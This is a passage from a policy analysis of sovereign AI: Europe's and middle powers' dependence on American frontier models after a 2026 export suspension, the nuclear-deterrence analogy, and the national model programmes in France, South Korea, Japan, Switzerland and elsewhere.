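The economic half of the first premise is still mostly a forecast. Shamir expected the loss of Fable 5 to slow Europe's economy only modestly, because most work does not need the most capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Shamir rates as comparable to Fable 5, was not under export controls, and open models were only months behind. Many companies already choose cheap Chinese models over the best American ones because they are good enough. European governments also had not built leading American models deeply into public services or critical infrastructure.

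Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if the gap between models is only a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth the cost of an all-out race. She would rather Europe developed smaller, more efficient models.

These are good reasons to doubt that losing one model for 18 days does lasting economic damage, but they are weaker for a long cut-off. Shamir accepts that the harm would compound if the restrictions lasted and the gap widened, and that European industry needs frontier models in the long run. Companies also become more dependent as they hand more work to AI agents. A firm that has rebuilt its software development around an American agent would lose more from a cut-off than one whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot.

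The argument is stronger for defence than for the rest of the economy. In most of the economy a slightly worse model does slightly worse work, but a military's tools have to match an opponent's. Cybersecurity is the clearest case. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A defender can use such a model to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them, but one with last year's model may be too slow against an attacker with this year's. Open models are also further behind in cybersecurity than in general use.

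The models that matter most for defence are also those a foreign government is most likely to withhold. The United States cited cybersecurity as the reason for both of its interventions in June. Governments have also withheld other military technology, as when the United States withdrew nuclear help from Britain and France. An ally's interests can also diverge from Washington's in the same crisis in which it needs the model. President Trump has demanded that Denmark, an American ally, surrender Greenland.

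A foreign supplier may also refuse particular military uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the American military could not get the terms it wanted from an American company, a European army would have little hope of doing so. And armed forces cannot easily send secret material to a foreign company's servers.

France has acted on these concerns. Its armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, announced in January 2026, that lets the forces use the company's models on French infrastructure. In November 2026 France took the lead in an AI defence resilience centre. It has also announced that it will replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier, and cited the loss of Anthropic's models as a reason, according to Tom's Hardware. By using Mistral, the French forces have accepted weaker models than the leading American ones in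 return for control.

A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. Thales UK belongs to a French group, so even this project has a foreign-owned partner.

The defence case has limits. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said after the June order that armed forces were using "the most capable models" in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity. But a drone in flight usually relies on specialised software small enough to fit on board, which a state can develop without a frontier language model.

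Even in cybersecurity, the model is only part of the defence. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 used a commercially available model and its own tools to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Skilled operators and good tools mattered as well as the model. RUSI also warns that fixating on the frontier can distract from basic measures such as secure logins and resistance to phishing, and the University of Surrey likewise advises governments to keep paying for those basics. The first premise is therefore well supported for finding and repairing software flaws, plausible for intelligence and military planning, and unproven for most civilian work.

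### Whether a domestic model would survive

The third premise is the weakest of the three tested here. A domestic model helps only if a cut-off removes the foreign alternatives but not the chips and cloud services the domestic model runs on. After the June order, a user who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 within minutes, so a less capable domestic model would have added little. A much wider cut-off would create a need for a domestic model but might also take away those chips and cloud services.

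| What the United States withdraws | What foreign users still have | What a domestic model adds |
|---|---|---|
| One company's newest models, as in June 2026 | Other American models and open-weight models | Little, unless it is better than these |
| All closed American models | Open-weight models | Something, if it is better or more trusted than these |
| Closed models and American cloud services | Computers in domestic hands | A working service, if it can run on those computers |
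| Models, cloud services and new chips | Chips already in the country | A working service, but no easy way to train a successor |

Dependence on foreign cloud services is the easiest weakness to overlook. Nolan cites official European figures showing that the EU relies on foreign providers for about 70% of its cloud computing. The June directive shows why running a French model on an American company's servers in Paris would offer little protection. The directive bound Anthropic, and through it affected customers everywhere. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would fight any government order to suspend their services in court. That may eventually help, but Anthropic also disagreed with its order and still switched off the models the same evening.

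Losing access to chips would cause harm more slowly. A ban on chip sales would leave a current model such as Upstage's Solar Open2 running but delay its successor. The US government already controls chip exports.

A cut-off could also slow domestic developers. If a Korean or French developer's programmers relied on American AI agents, they would become less productive just when their country most needed a better model. A developer that relied on distilling a stronger foreign model would lose access to it, and one that retrained foreign open-weight models might never get a newer one. These delays would do the most harm in cyber defence, where the case for a domestic model is strongest and models need frequent updates because software and methods of attack keep changing.

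Tarassenko told the Lords that the Alan Turing Institute could lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model might well be useful for public services, and the government could run it on its own terms. But it is much less likely to match Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, the capability Britain's security agencies would miss most. Advocates who cite the June cut-off to justify a cheap model are therefore proposing one that probably would not replace what the country lost.

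A domestic model also has to compete with what people can already download. After the June order, even American companies rushed to arrange backup contracts with foreign providers of open-weight models, the security executive Alex Stamos told The Verge. The best of those models are Chinese, and Tarassenko argued that Britain should not rely on them either, "for obvious reasons". But nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded, so the remaining worries are hidden flaws in the weights and the chance that the next version is never released. A domestic model that is weaker than Kimi is worth its price only to users for whom those worries outweigh the difference in quality.

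## The comparison with nuclear weapons

Advocates of sovereign AI, especially in France, often compare a national model with a national nuclear deterrent. If the comparison holds, even a model well behind the frontier may be worth its price, because France and Britain have long relied on nuclear forces far smaller than Russia's. Two attempts by allies to share nuclear weapons failed, so the comparison is also relevant to proposals for a joint model.

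### Who makes the comparison

Days after the June 2026 suspension, Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, asked in parliament how the French would feel if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Donald Trump. Midy recalled that everyone had laughed when de Gaulle decided in 1958 to give France the bomb, and that the country had succeeded after fifteen years of heavy investment. He said sovereign AI needed "the same type of decision". Roland Lescure, the economy minister, found the parallel relevant and pointed to €650 million in new money for research, infrastructure and companies (Assemblée nationale, *Accès à Fable 5*). Another deputy, Xavier Albertini, told Lescure that AI "is no longer a market, it is a weapon" (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, 2026).

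Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, which sells AI to the French forces, had made a narrower claim a month earlier. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026), he told deputies that AI is a decisive factor in deterrence because an army facing Russian drones guided by AI needs AI of its own to counter them. But he also compared AI to electricity. In October Macron devoted a whole defence council, the president's meeting on national security, to AI. In *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, Loupia (2026) took this to mean that AI now ranked with nuclear weapons and space.

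Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) draw a different conclusion from the same comparison in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They think that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier and should copy Japan instead of France. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the plutonium, industry and engineers to make them fairly quickly, which strategists call nuclear latency. Their "AI latency" would be the ability to build a good-enough model in a crisis.

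In the United States, the comparison is usually with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a similar programme for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A former British defence secretary, writing for RUSI, instead uses the scale of the nuclear threat to argue for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

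People have therefore used the comparison with nuclear weapons to argue for building AI, preparing to build it, racing to build it and prohibiting it. The advice that follows from the comparison depends on which features AI shares with nuclear weapons.

### Britain loses American help and gets it back

Britain had a bomb project before the United States did. In 1943 the two governments merged their work under the secret Quebec Agreement, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any other state, even Britain and Canada, which had helped produce it. Most of Congress did not know what the wartime agreement had promised, so the damage to Britain was partly inadvertent. Some observers believe the harm to allies in June 2026 was also partly inadvertent.

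A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 that Britain would make its own bomb. They feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe again, and that Britain would stop being a great power. *British nuclear weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of the programme up to the first test at £100 million, around 0.5% of GDP at the time. The same share of France's annual GDP today would be about €15 billion. That is more than twenty times the new money Lescure mentioned, though his figure excludes what France was already spending on AI.

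The test succeeded on 3 October 1952. Less than a month later the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, which was hundreds of times more powerful, and Britain was behind again. Britain took five more years to test a hydrogen bomb successfully.

That test, in November 1957, came a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The launch had made the American government more interested in its allies' scientists. In 1958 Congress amended the law to permit the exchange of weapons information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified, having spent eleven years on an independent bomb. The Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, which the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called "the Great Prize", allowed the two states to exchange nuclear designs, materials and technology again. Britain was soon building warheads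 based on an American design. It still depended on the United States, but its own programme had secured better terms.

The risk of that dependence became obvious within five years. In 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile for carrying nuclear warheads, and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers in flight. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because of failed tests and rising costs, which left Britain's bombers without a future weapon. Many in London suspected a plot to end the British deterrent. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist whom Kennedy asked to investigate, found mostly misunderstanding, with each government waiting for the other to speak.

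Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December and secured a better weapon, the submarine-launched Polaris missile. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and buy the missiles from the United States. It also agreed to assign the force to NATO, except when "supreme national interests" were at stake. Britain still uses American missiles, now Trident. An independent British commission concluded in 2014 that if the United States withdrew all its help, the British force would probably last for months rather than years.

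### Why France built alone

Midy's history needs correcting, because the governments of the Fourth Republic, which fell in 1958, did most to start the French nuclear weapons programme. De Gaulle founded the atomic energy commission in 1945, but Yannick Pincé, one of three historians in Diploweb's *Entretien. Quelle est l’histoire de la dissuasion nucléaire française ?*, lists the belief that de Gaulle created the French bomb as a common error. Pincé cites a five-year plan of 1952 and decisions by prime ministers Pierre Mendès France in 1954 and Guy Mollet in 1956. Mollet ordered a test site and the prototype of the Mirage IV, France's first nuclear bomber.

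France tested its first bomb in February 1960, less than two years after de Gaulle returned to power. Midy's figure of fifteen years is much closer to the time between 1945 and the test. France could not have built a bomb so soon after a single bold decision unless it already had reactors, trained staff and a test site, or was already preparing them. This supports Ward-Jackson and McBride's emphasis on preparation more than Midy's emphasis on political will.

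France's reasons for going alone had accumulated. France had fallen to Germany in 1940 while the United States stayed out of the war. In 1956 France and Britain invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal, and American financial pressure on Britain forced them to stop while the Soviet Union hinted at missile attacks on both countries. By then Soviet weapons were starting to threaten American cities, and de Gaulle doubted that any American president would risk New York to save Paris. The United States might keep every treaty in peacetime and still not defend France in a war.

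Pierre Marie Gallois, an air force general, supplied the theory in the 1950s. It explains how a small state could deter a superpower. One can write the argument as an inequality. An attack makes sense only if

V > p × D

where V is what the attacker would gain by conquering the small state, D is the damage that retaliation would do, and p is the probability that retaliation comes. France was worth less to the Soviet Union than several Soviet cities. A force able to destroy those cities was therefore enough, even if the Soviet Union had many times more warheads. Gallois also thought that p was low when one state promised to retaliate on behalf of another, since it would be inviting its own destruction. In his view only a national force was fully credible.

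The weak point is p, because a small force deters only if it would survive a surprise attack and get through the enemy's defences, and if its leader would give the order. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1962 that small independent nuclear forces were "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". Critics of sovereign models now make some of the same complaints. From the early 1970s, France partly answered McNamara by putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. It had about 290 warheads in 2025, when Russia's military stockpile was roughly fifteen times as large.

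### Two failed attempts at sharing

Before de Gaulle returned to power, France had been prepared to share the development of nuclear weapons. In November 1957 the French, Italian and West German defence ministers agreed to develop advanced weapons together, including nuclear ones. In April 1958 they agreed to split the cost of a plant in France to enrich uranium, the process that makes it usable in a bomb, with France and West Germany each paying 45% and Italy 10%. West Germany's 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil did not rule out joining a project in France.

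The plan alarmed the existing nuclear powers. American and British diplomats were already uneasy about Franco-German cooperation in the summer of 1957, according to the archive's summary of *Letter from Max Isenbergh, Special Assistant for Atomic Energy, to Robert Schaetzel* (Isenbergh, 1957). Jean Laloy, the French foreign ministry's director of European affairs, also had doubts, which he confided to the American embassy (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *US Embassy Paris Telegram 3600 to Department of State*, 1958). In March 1958 a British diplomat reported that Britain's military chiefs wanted the deterrent to stay under exclusively American and British control.

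De Gaulle ended the nuclear part of the agreement within weeks of taking office in June 1958. France was by then close to a bomb of its own, and he wanted it under French control. *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, collects progress reports from the agreement's sub-commissions, so some of them were still working two years later. In a report of May 1963, in the same archive, the CIA and the American atomic energy commission judged that France had underestimated the cost of its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte and so had a reason to consider German money, but France finished the plant without it.

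An earlier and less ambitious scheme may be more relevant to AI. In 1956 the six states that were about to found the European Economic Community considered building a joint enrichment plant. That February President Eisenhower, who wanted to dissuade them, offered to sell or lease them 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for research reactors and power stations. A month later Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister leading the talks, conceded that the offer made a European plant less important. In November the US government confirmed that the price would be attractive. France tried again in December, but the talks never got past technical discussions, according to CVCE's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*. The United States had weakened the project without threatening anyone, and an American government that disliked a joint European model could do the same by offering the participating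 countries cheap, guaranteed access to American models.

The second attempt to share the weapons themselves was the Multilateral Force, which the United States first proposed in 1960 and promoted strongly after Nassau. It would have been a jointly owned NATO fleet. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships, each with eight Polaris missiles and a crew from several countries. Supporters hoped it would give West Germany a role in nuclear defence without a German bomb.

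The members could not agree on who would decide to fire the fleet's missiles. The United States insisted on a veto, so the European members would have paid for missiles they could not use without American consent. If each European member also had a veto, an enemy might conclude that nobody would ever fire. France refused to take part, Britain proposed a different force, and the Soviet Union objected to any German share in the weapons. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and NATO later settled for a committee where members discuss nuclear planning.

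Even close partners keep the decision to use their nuclear weapons to themselves. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces, but a British minister told parliament that the prime minister alone still controls the British weapons, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*.

Launching a jointly owned nuclear weapon exposes every owner to retaliation, so each wants a say in the decision. Partners in an AI project would avoid that dispute because each could take a copy of the weights and run it as it chose. They would still have to agree on what to train and how to keep the copies secure. The Franco-German-Italian case is more worrying because the partner closest to success left as soon as it thought it could finish alone. A joint AI laboratory could lose its strongest member in the same way.

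### Whether a small capability is enough

Gallois's inequality doesn't include the size of the attacker's arsenal. If Russia doubled its warheads, France would be no more valuable as a conquest and French missiles would do no less damage, so the standard a small force has to meet is roughly fixed.

Some uses of AI also have a fixed standard. A model that summarises medical letters well will still do so after a better one is released. In cybersecurity and much of warfare, though, how good a model needs to be depends on what the opponent has. Strategists call Gallois's kind of deterrence "punishment", because it threatens damage afterwards, and distinguish it from "denial", which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail. The drone defences that Mensch described are a form of denial, and they are more like fighter aircraft than nuclear weapons because they only work if they keep up with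 the drones they face.

A state might try to use AI to deter by punishment, threatening cyberattacks of its own, but it would struggle to make the threat credible. A nuclear test demonstrates a weapon's power without making the next one less effective, whereas demonstrating a cyberattack shows the victim which software flaw to fix.

Writers on sovereign models also disagree about how much is enough. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that if the frontier is vital and America is unreliable, a state that wants a truly sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". Leicht is among the critics who dispute those premises, but thinks the evidence for them is growing. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national models that do not compete at the frontier. Access to American frontier AI would remain the priority, and the national model would be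 an "always-on fallback".

Each position makes sense for different uses. A fallback is adequate for uses where the standard is fixed, although a free open-weight model may also meet that need. For cyber defence, Leicht's conclusion is closer to the truth.

Nuclear powers also have to reassess how much capability is enough, but only every few decades. In the 1970s Britain began a costly upgrade of Polaris because of Soviet missile defences around Moscow. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* argues that keeping a single missile submarine on patrol suited the decades after the Cold War but may no longer be enough.

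### Use, ageing and copying

A nuclear deterrent works best when nobody fires it. It needs no customers, and it protects citizens who never think about it. A language model does almost nothing for the economy unless people such as doctors, programmers and officials use it every day, and they will resist using it if a better foreign model costs the same. The French government can't easily order French companies to rely on a French chatbot the way it can order its army to rely on French missiles.

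An unused model could deter in one way. If a state can replace a foreign model quickly, it has less to fear from a threat to withdraw that model, and the supplier gains less by making the threat. Ward-Jackson and McBride mean this when they say that latency brings deterrence as well as resilience. The effect is limited by the share of the loss that the replacement would cover.

A sound warhead design can stay in service for decades, and Britain kept Polaris for 28 years. Warheads do need maintenance. Many are boosted with tritium, a form of hydrogen that engineers have to replenish because half of it decays about every twelve years. But a model that nobody updates falls another year behind the frontier every year. The 1950s, when weapons were changing quickly, are a closer parallel than the settled arsenals that came later. Britain tested its first fission bomb in October 1952, seven years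 after the United States, which tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device the next month. Britain's bombs could still destroy cities, so the money spent on them was not wasted, whereas money spent on an outclassed cyber-defence model would be.

The biggest difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that a model can be copied. Every bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and making that material was the slowest and most expensive part of the early programmes. If three countries had shared thirty warheads, they would have had ten each, but all three can have a full copy of a shared model at almost no extra cost, although each still needs chips to run it. Pooling is therefore much more attractive for AI than it was for the bomb.

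It also makes a lead harder to protect. According to the Conseil de l’IA et du numérique's *Dependance Day* (2026), Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek very probably closed much of their gap with American ones by training their models on stronger models' answers, a technique called distillation. Fable 5 had safeguards against this and limited its own performance when it detected an attempt to train a "student model". Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to distillation, because enriched uranium has to be physically produced or acquired. Chinese and American companies also publish model weights for anyone to download, whereas no nuclear power has given its weapons away. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear parallel to the public release of such a powerful and general tool.

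The nearest equivalent of fissile material is the AI chip. The United States restricts chip exports, as it once refused to sell France a supercomputer that French bomb designers wanted. Any European model would depend on American-designed chips much as Britain depends on American missiles, and in both cases the existing stock would keep working for a while after a cut-off. But chips are made by the million for private buyers, so a state willing to pay can stockpile them openly in peacetime.

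### What governments can infer

The best-supported lesson is that a close ally may withhold something vital even without hostile intent. Congress was largely unaware of Britain's claims when it cut Britain off in 1946. Kennedy's officials cancelled Skybolt because it was expensive and kept failing, and a security scare led to the suspension of June 2026. A government that considers only whether Washington is friendly will therefore underestimate the risk.

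A state's own work can also improve the terms on which it gets help, as Britain's did in the 1958 agreement. But by then Britain had already built the kind of weapon that American law had kept from it, so the United States gave away much less by sharing. A developer a year behind the frontier would give Washington no similar reason to share. A middle power may have more to gain from controlling something that the leaders need. In *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell advises small powers to find "at least a medium-sized cudgel". The obvious example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

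Midy's conclusion, that France can repeat with AI what it did with the bomb, is much weaker. France could stop at a few hundred warheads because that was enough to deter. With AI, it would have to keep pace with the leaders indefinitely in the fields where a sovereign model matters most. A modest national model can still be worth buying as a backup, but the nuclear precedent is no reason to think it would make the country secure.

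Latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without already having one, applies better to AI, but AI capability needs constant upkeep. Japan will still have its plutonium in twenty years, whereas a team that has not trained a model for two years is out of practice and its chips are ageing. Ward-Jackson and McBride therefore want a permanent laboratory that constantly adapts open-weight models, shared computing capacity, and governments that routinely switch between suppliers. Participating states would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, in an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

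Such a coalition could probably produce a mid-sized model fairly fast, since Upstage trained Solar Open2 in the equivalent of twelve weeks on 1,000 chips. It would need to have the chips already, and for the first weeks it would have to rely on models it had already downloaded. If it had started training on the day Fable 5 disappeared, Fable 5 would have become available again more than two months before the new model was ready.

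## What national programmes have built

Several middle powers already have teams that can train a large model, but France, South Korea and Japan have not reached the frontier. France has Mistral, whose latest model is among the best open-weight models at programming. South Korea's national contest produced a series of large models within a year, and the government then decided it needed something stronger. Japan has promised about $6 billion, but the company at the centre of its effort has not yet released a model.

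Governments pursue these programmes partly because they fear being cut off from American models. They also want to support domestic industry, give local engineers practice, and have models that handle the national language well and suit national law and public services. These other reasons would still apply if the United States guaranteed permanent access.

### France

Mistral AI is a national champion, a domestic company that a government favours with money, contracts or protection. The French state supports it mainly as a shareholder and a customer. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest equity round by any European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports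 that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders. Luxembourg invested for the first time, while Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, increased its stake, as did ASML, Nvidia and several American venture capital firms.

The announcement does not give the number of votes the foreign investors hold. Nvidia also makes the chips Mistral uses to train its models, so American export controls could obstruct Mistral's next model regardless of who owns the company.

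Mistral previewed its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026. It has a trillion weights but uses only 49 billion to produce each fragment of text, which keeps running costs down. Mistral trained it from scratch in its own European data centres, using 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Mistral trained its predecessor, Large 3, which had 675 billion weights, on 3,000 chips of an older type.

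Large 4's two months on 4,000 chips amount to nearly six million GPU-hours, about three times what Upstage used for Solar Open2. If each chip did 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for this generation, the total was roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a fifth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. Even at twice that rate, Large 4 would fall well short of the threshold.

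Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning before it published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, and its figures give the claim some support. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether the maintainer of a software project would accept the model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best Chinese model in the comparison, scored 19.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on the command line, Large 4 scored 41% and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 40%. These leads are tiny, and Mistral chose which tests to publish. Franzen cautions that results on another programming test, which Mistral used to promote the preview, depend heavily on how testers set up each model.

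Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 scoring 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, behind two Chinese open models at 56% and 57%. The company's summary nevertheless says Large 4 leads open models at defensive security. The model did refuse 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models.

Mistral also published a comparison in which human graders chose between pairs of answers to programming requests without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Large 4 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 64% of the time, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5, a leading American model from Anthropic, to Large 4 78% of the time. Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than a week after Mistral released Large 4's.

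France's armed forces are Mistral's most important public customer. Their three-year framework agreement also covers the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The civil service has been more tentative. The state's digital directorate, DINUM, tested Mistral's proprietary models in various products until June 2026 under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). French universities are trying Mistral Medium 3.1 and the company's chatbot this year before signing a framework contract, according to Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026).

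The French state has spent little on AI for its own offices. From 2023 to 2025, DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI, government departments €26.2 million and the public employment service €18.7 million, according to *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by the government inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA. The total across all suppliers, about €54 million, is less than 2% of what investors put into Mistral in a single round. The inspectorates also found the spending fragmented and poorly coordinated.

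### South Korea

In June 2025, South Korea began a contest among companies to produce a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government lends the teams chips and other support, and eliminates some of them at each stage. The first five teams proposed licences that would let other companies use their models commercially, according to *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (The Korea Times, 2025).

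By August 2026 four teams remained, including Motif Technologies, a late replacement for those eliminated in the dispute over foreign components. On an international index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Motif's model scored 47 with 314 billion weights, Upstage's 37 with 250 billion, SK Telecom's 35 with 688 billion, and LG's 31 with 750 billion (Han and Kim, 2026, *Second Round of Dokpamo*). The two smallest models outscored the two largest. 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, report that LG's research chief defended building a much bigger model as a necessary step towards the frontier, even though it made the latest gains look modest.

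Motif was nevertheless eliminated. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, an expert panel for 35 and users for 25. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, report final totals of 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif. Motif came last with both the experts and the users.

The ministry's method of converting the international scores also hurt Motif. The index was worth 25 points, and the ministry gave each team roughly a quarter of its raw score, so Motif's lead of 16 over LG shrank to about 4. If the ministry had used the equally ordinary method of giving the top scorer all 25 points and scaling the others in proportion, Motif would have finished third and kept its state support in place of LG. The ministry says it agreed its method with the teams beforehand and that none objected.

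By then the government had begun to doubt the whole design of the contest. Each team in the third round gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which cost some 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister, told reporters in October that this much support could not produce a frontier model, and that companies and experts agreed the country should concentrate its resources (안). Nam reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted in August that the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

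The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. The government also plans a separate frontier programme from March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). That is more than twenty times the roughly 200 billion won spent on the contest so far (Herald Economy, 2026, *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란*). The state will invest the money as equity and wants private investors to match it. The contest's finalists will not get the money automatically. Officials intend to invite bids as soon as parliament passes the 2027 budget and to choose a recipient around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

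Even South Korea's frontier programme has a limited goal. Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to match the richest American companies, but that the country could hope for a model close to China's best. ETNews (2026) reports a more ambitious official aim, to surpass the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Those models are already free to download, so if the programme only matches them, South Korea will have to justify spending billions by distrust of Chinese suppliers or by the skills gained.

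Bae argues that the two programmes serve different needs, with cheap specialised models for industry and a frontier model for cybersecurity and hard scientific problems. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University replies that the contest also set out to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejects the government's explanation that the AI landscape has changed, because American and Chinese models were already improving quickly when the contest began. Han's argument is stronger, because a target of 95% of the leaders' performance rises as their models improve, yet the government fixed the support for each team as though the target would stay the same.

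### Japan

Japan began by spreading its money among many developers. Since February 2024, the economy ministry has helped companies and universities pay for computing through a programme called GENIAC. The largest Japanese models have about 700 billion parameters, according to DIGITIMES, so Japanese developers can already build at the same scale as South Korea's.

The newer effort concentrates resources in a single company, now called Noetra, which has 44 investors. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda formed it in April 2026, with three large banks and two steelmakers among the investors, and planned for it to have about 100 AI engineers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At its launch, the company planned to apply to a national research agency for support from a five-year programme worth 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion), according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*.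 That sum is the budget for the whole programme, so Noetra's share could be much smaller.

Noetra is building models for robots and other machines, which the industry calls physical AI. It plans to start with a model that reasons and follows instructions in Japanese. By fiscal 2028 it wants a model that handles text, images, video and sound together, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands physical space. It will release the models in stages but has not promised to publish the weights.

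The timetable is slow by the standards of the field. Noetra will first rent computing capacity from Japanese providers. Construction of its own cluster, with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, starts in April 2027, and the cluster should open in June 2028. It will have nearly seven times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4, and each will be more powerful. But the world's new computing capacity will have quadrupled by the time the cluster opens if it keeps doubling every nine months.

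Noetra may have more time to build a competitive model for robots than it would for a chatbot. Its investors include the industrial robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, and dozens of manufacturers that could supply data from their factories. Such data is much harder for an American company to collect than public text. SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, expects the data held by Japanese companies to be a key competitive strength. The main uncertainty is whether these companies, many of them rivals, will share their best data with a joint venture that has no results yet.

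### India, the Emirates, Switzerland and Britain

India and the United Arab Emirates have relied more openly on foreign partners. In February 2026 they agreed to install an Emirati-funded supercomputer in India. The Emirati state-owned group G42 will build it with a university in Abu Dhabi and the American chip company Cerebras, and Indian rules will govern the data (Joshi 2026). In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they can avoid relying wholly on the United States or China by spreading their dependence among several partners.

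The deal gives India computing capacity that it does not have to buy, and legal authority over the data. It does little to protect India from an American veto, because Cerebras's chips are subject to American export controls, just as Nvidia's are. The Emirates have plenty of money and chips, but they too have built on a foreign model. In 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on a version of Alibaba's Qwen. India also has a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of roughly $1.2 billion over five years. In 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to train a model from scratch.

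Switzerland's Apertus is the most open of the national models and one of the smallest. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40% of it non-English. Apertus was never meant to compete with the leading models. Its makers can claim to have shown that public institutions can train a usable model using only freely available data.

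Britain is at an earlier stage. It has a £1.1 billion plan, and in November 2026 the Alan Turing Institute published a roadmap for a medium-sized open-weight model. The roadmap matches Lord Tarassenko's advice to the House of Lords and would put Britain closer to Switzerland's approach than to South Korea's new one.

The main programmes compare as follows.

| | France | South Korea | Japan | Switzerland |
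|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Shareholdings and state contracts | About $150 million so far; $3.5 billion planned | Up to $6.3 billion over five years, for several projects | Public university and supercomputer budgets |
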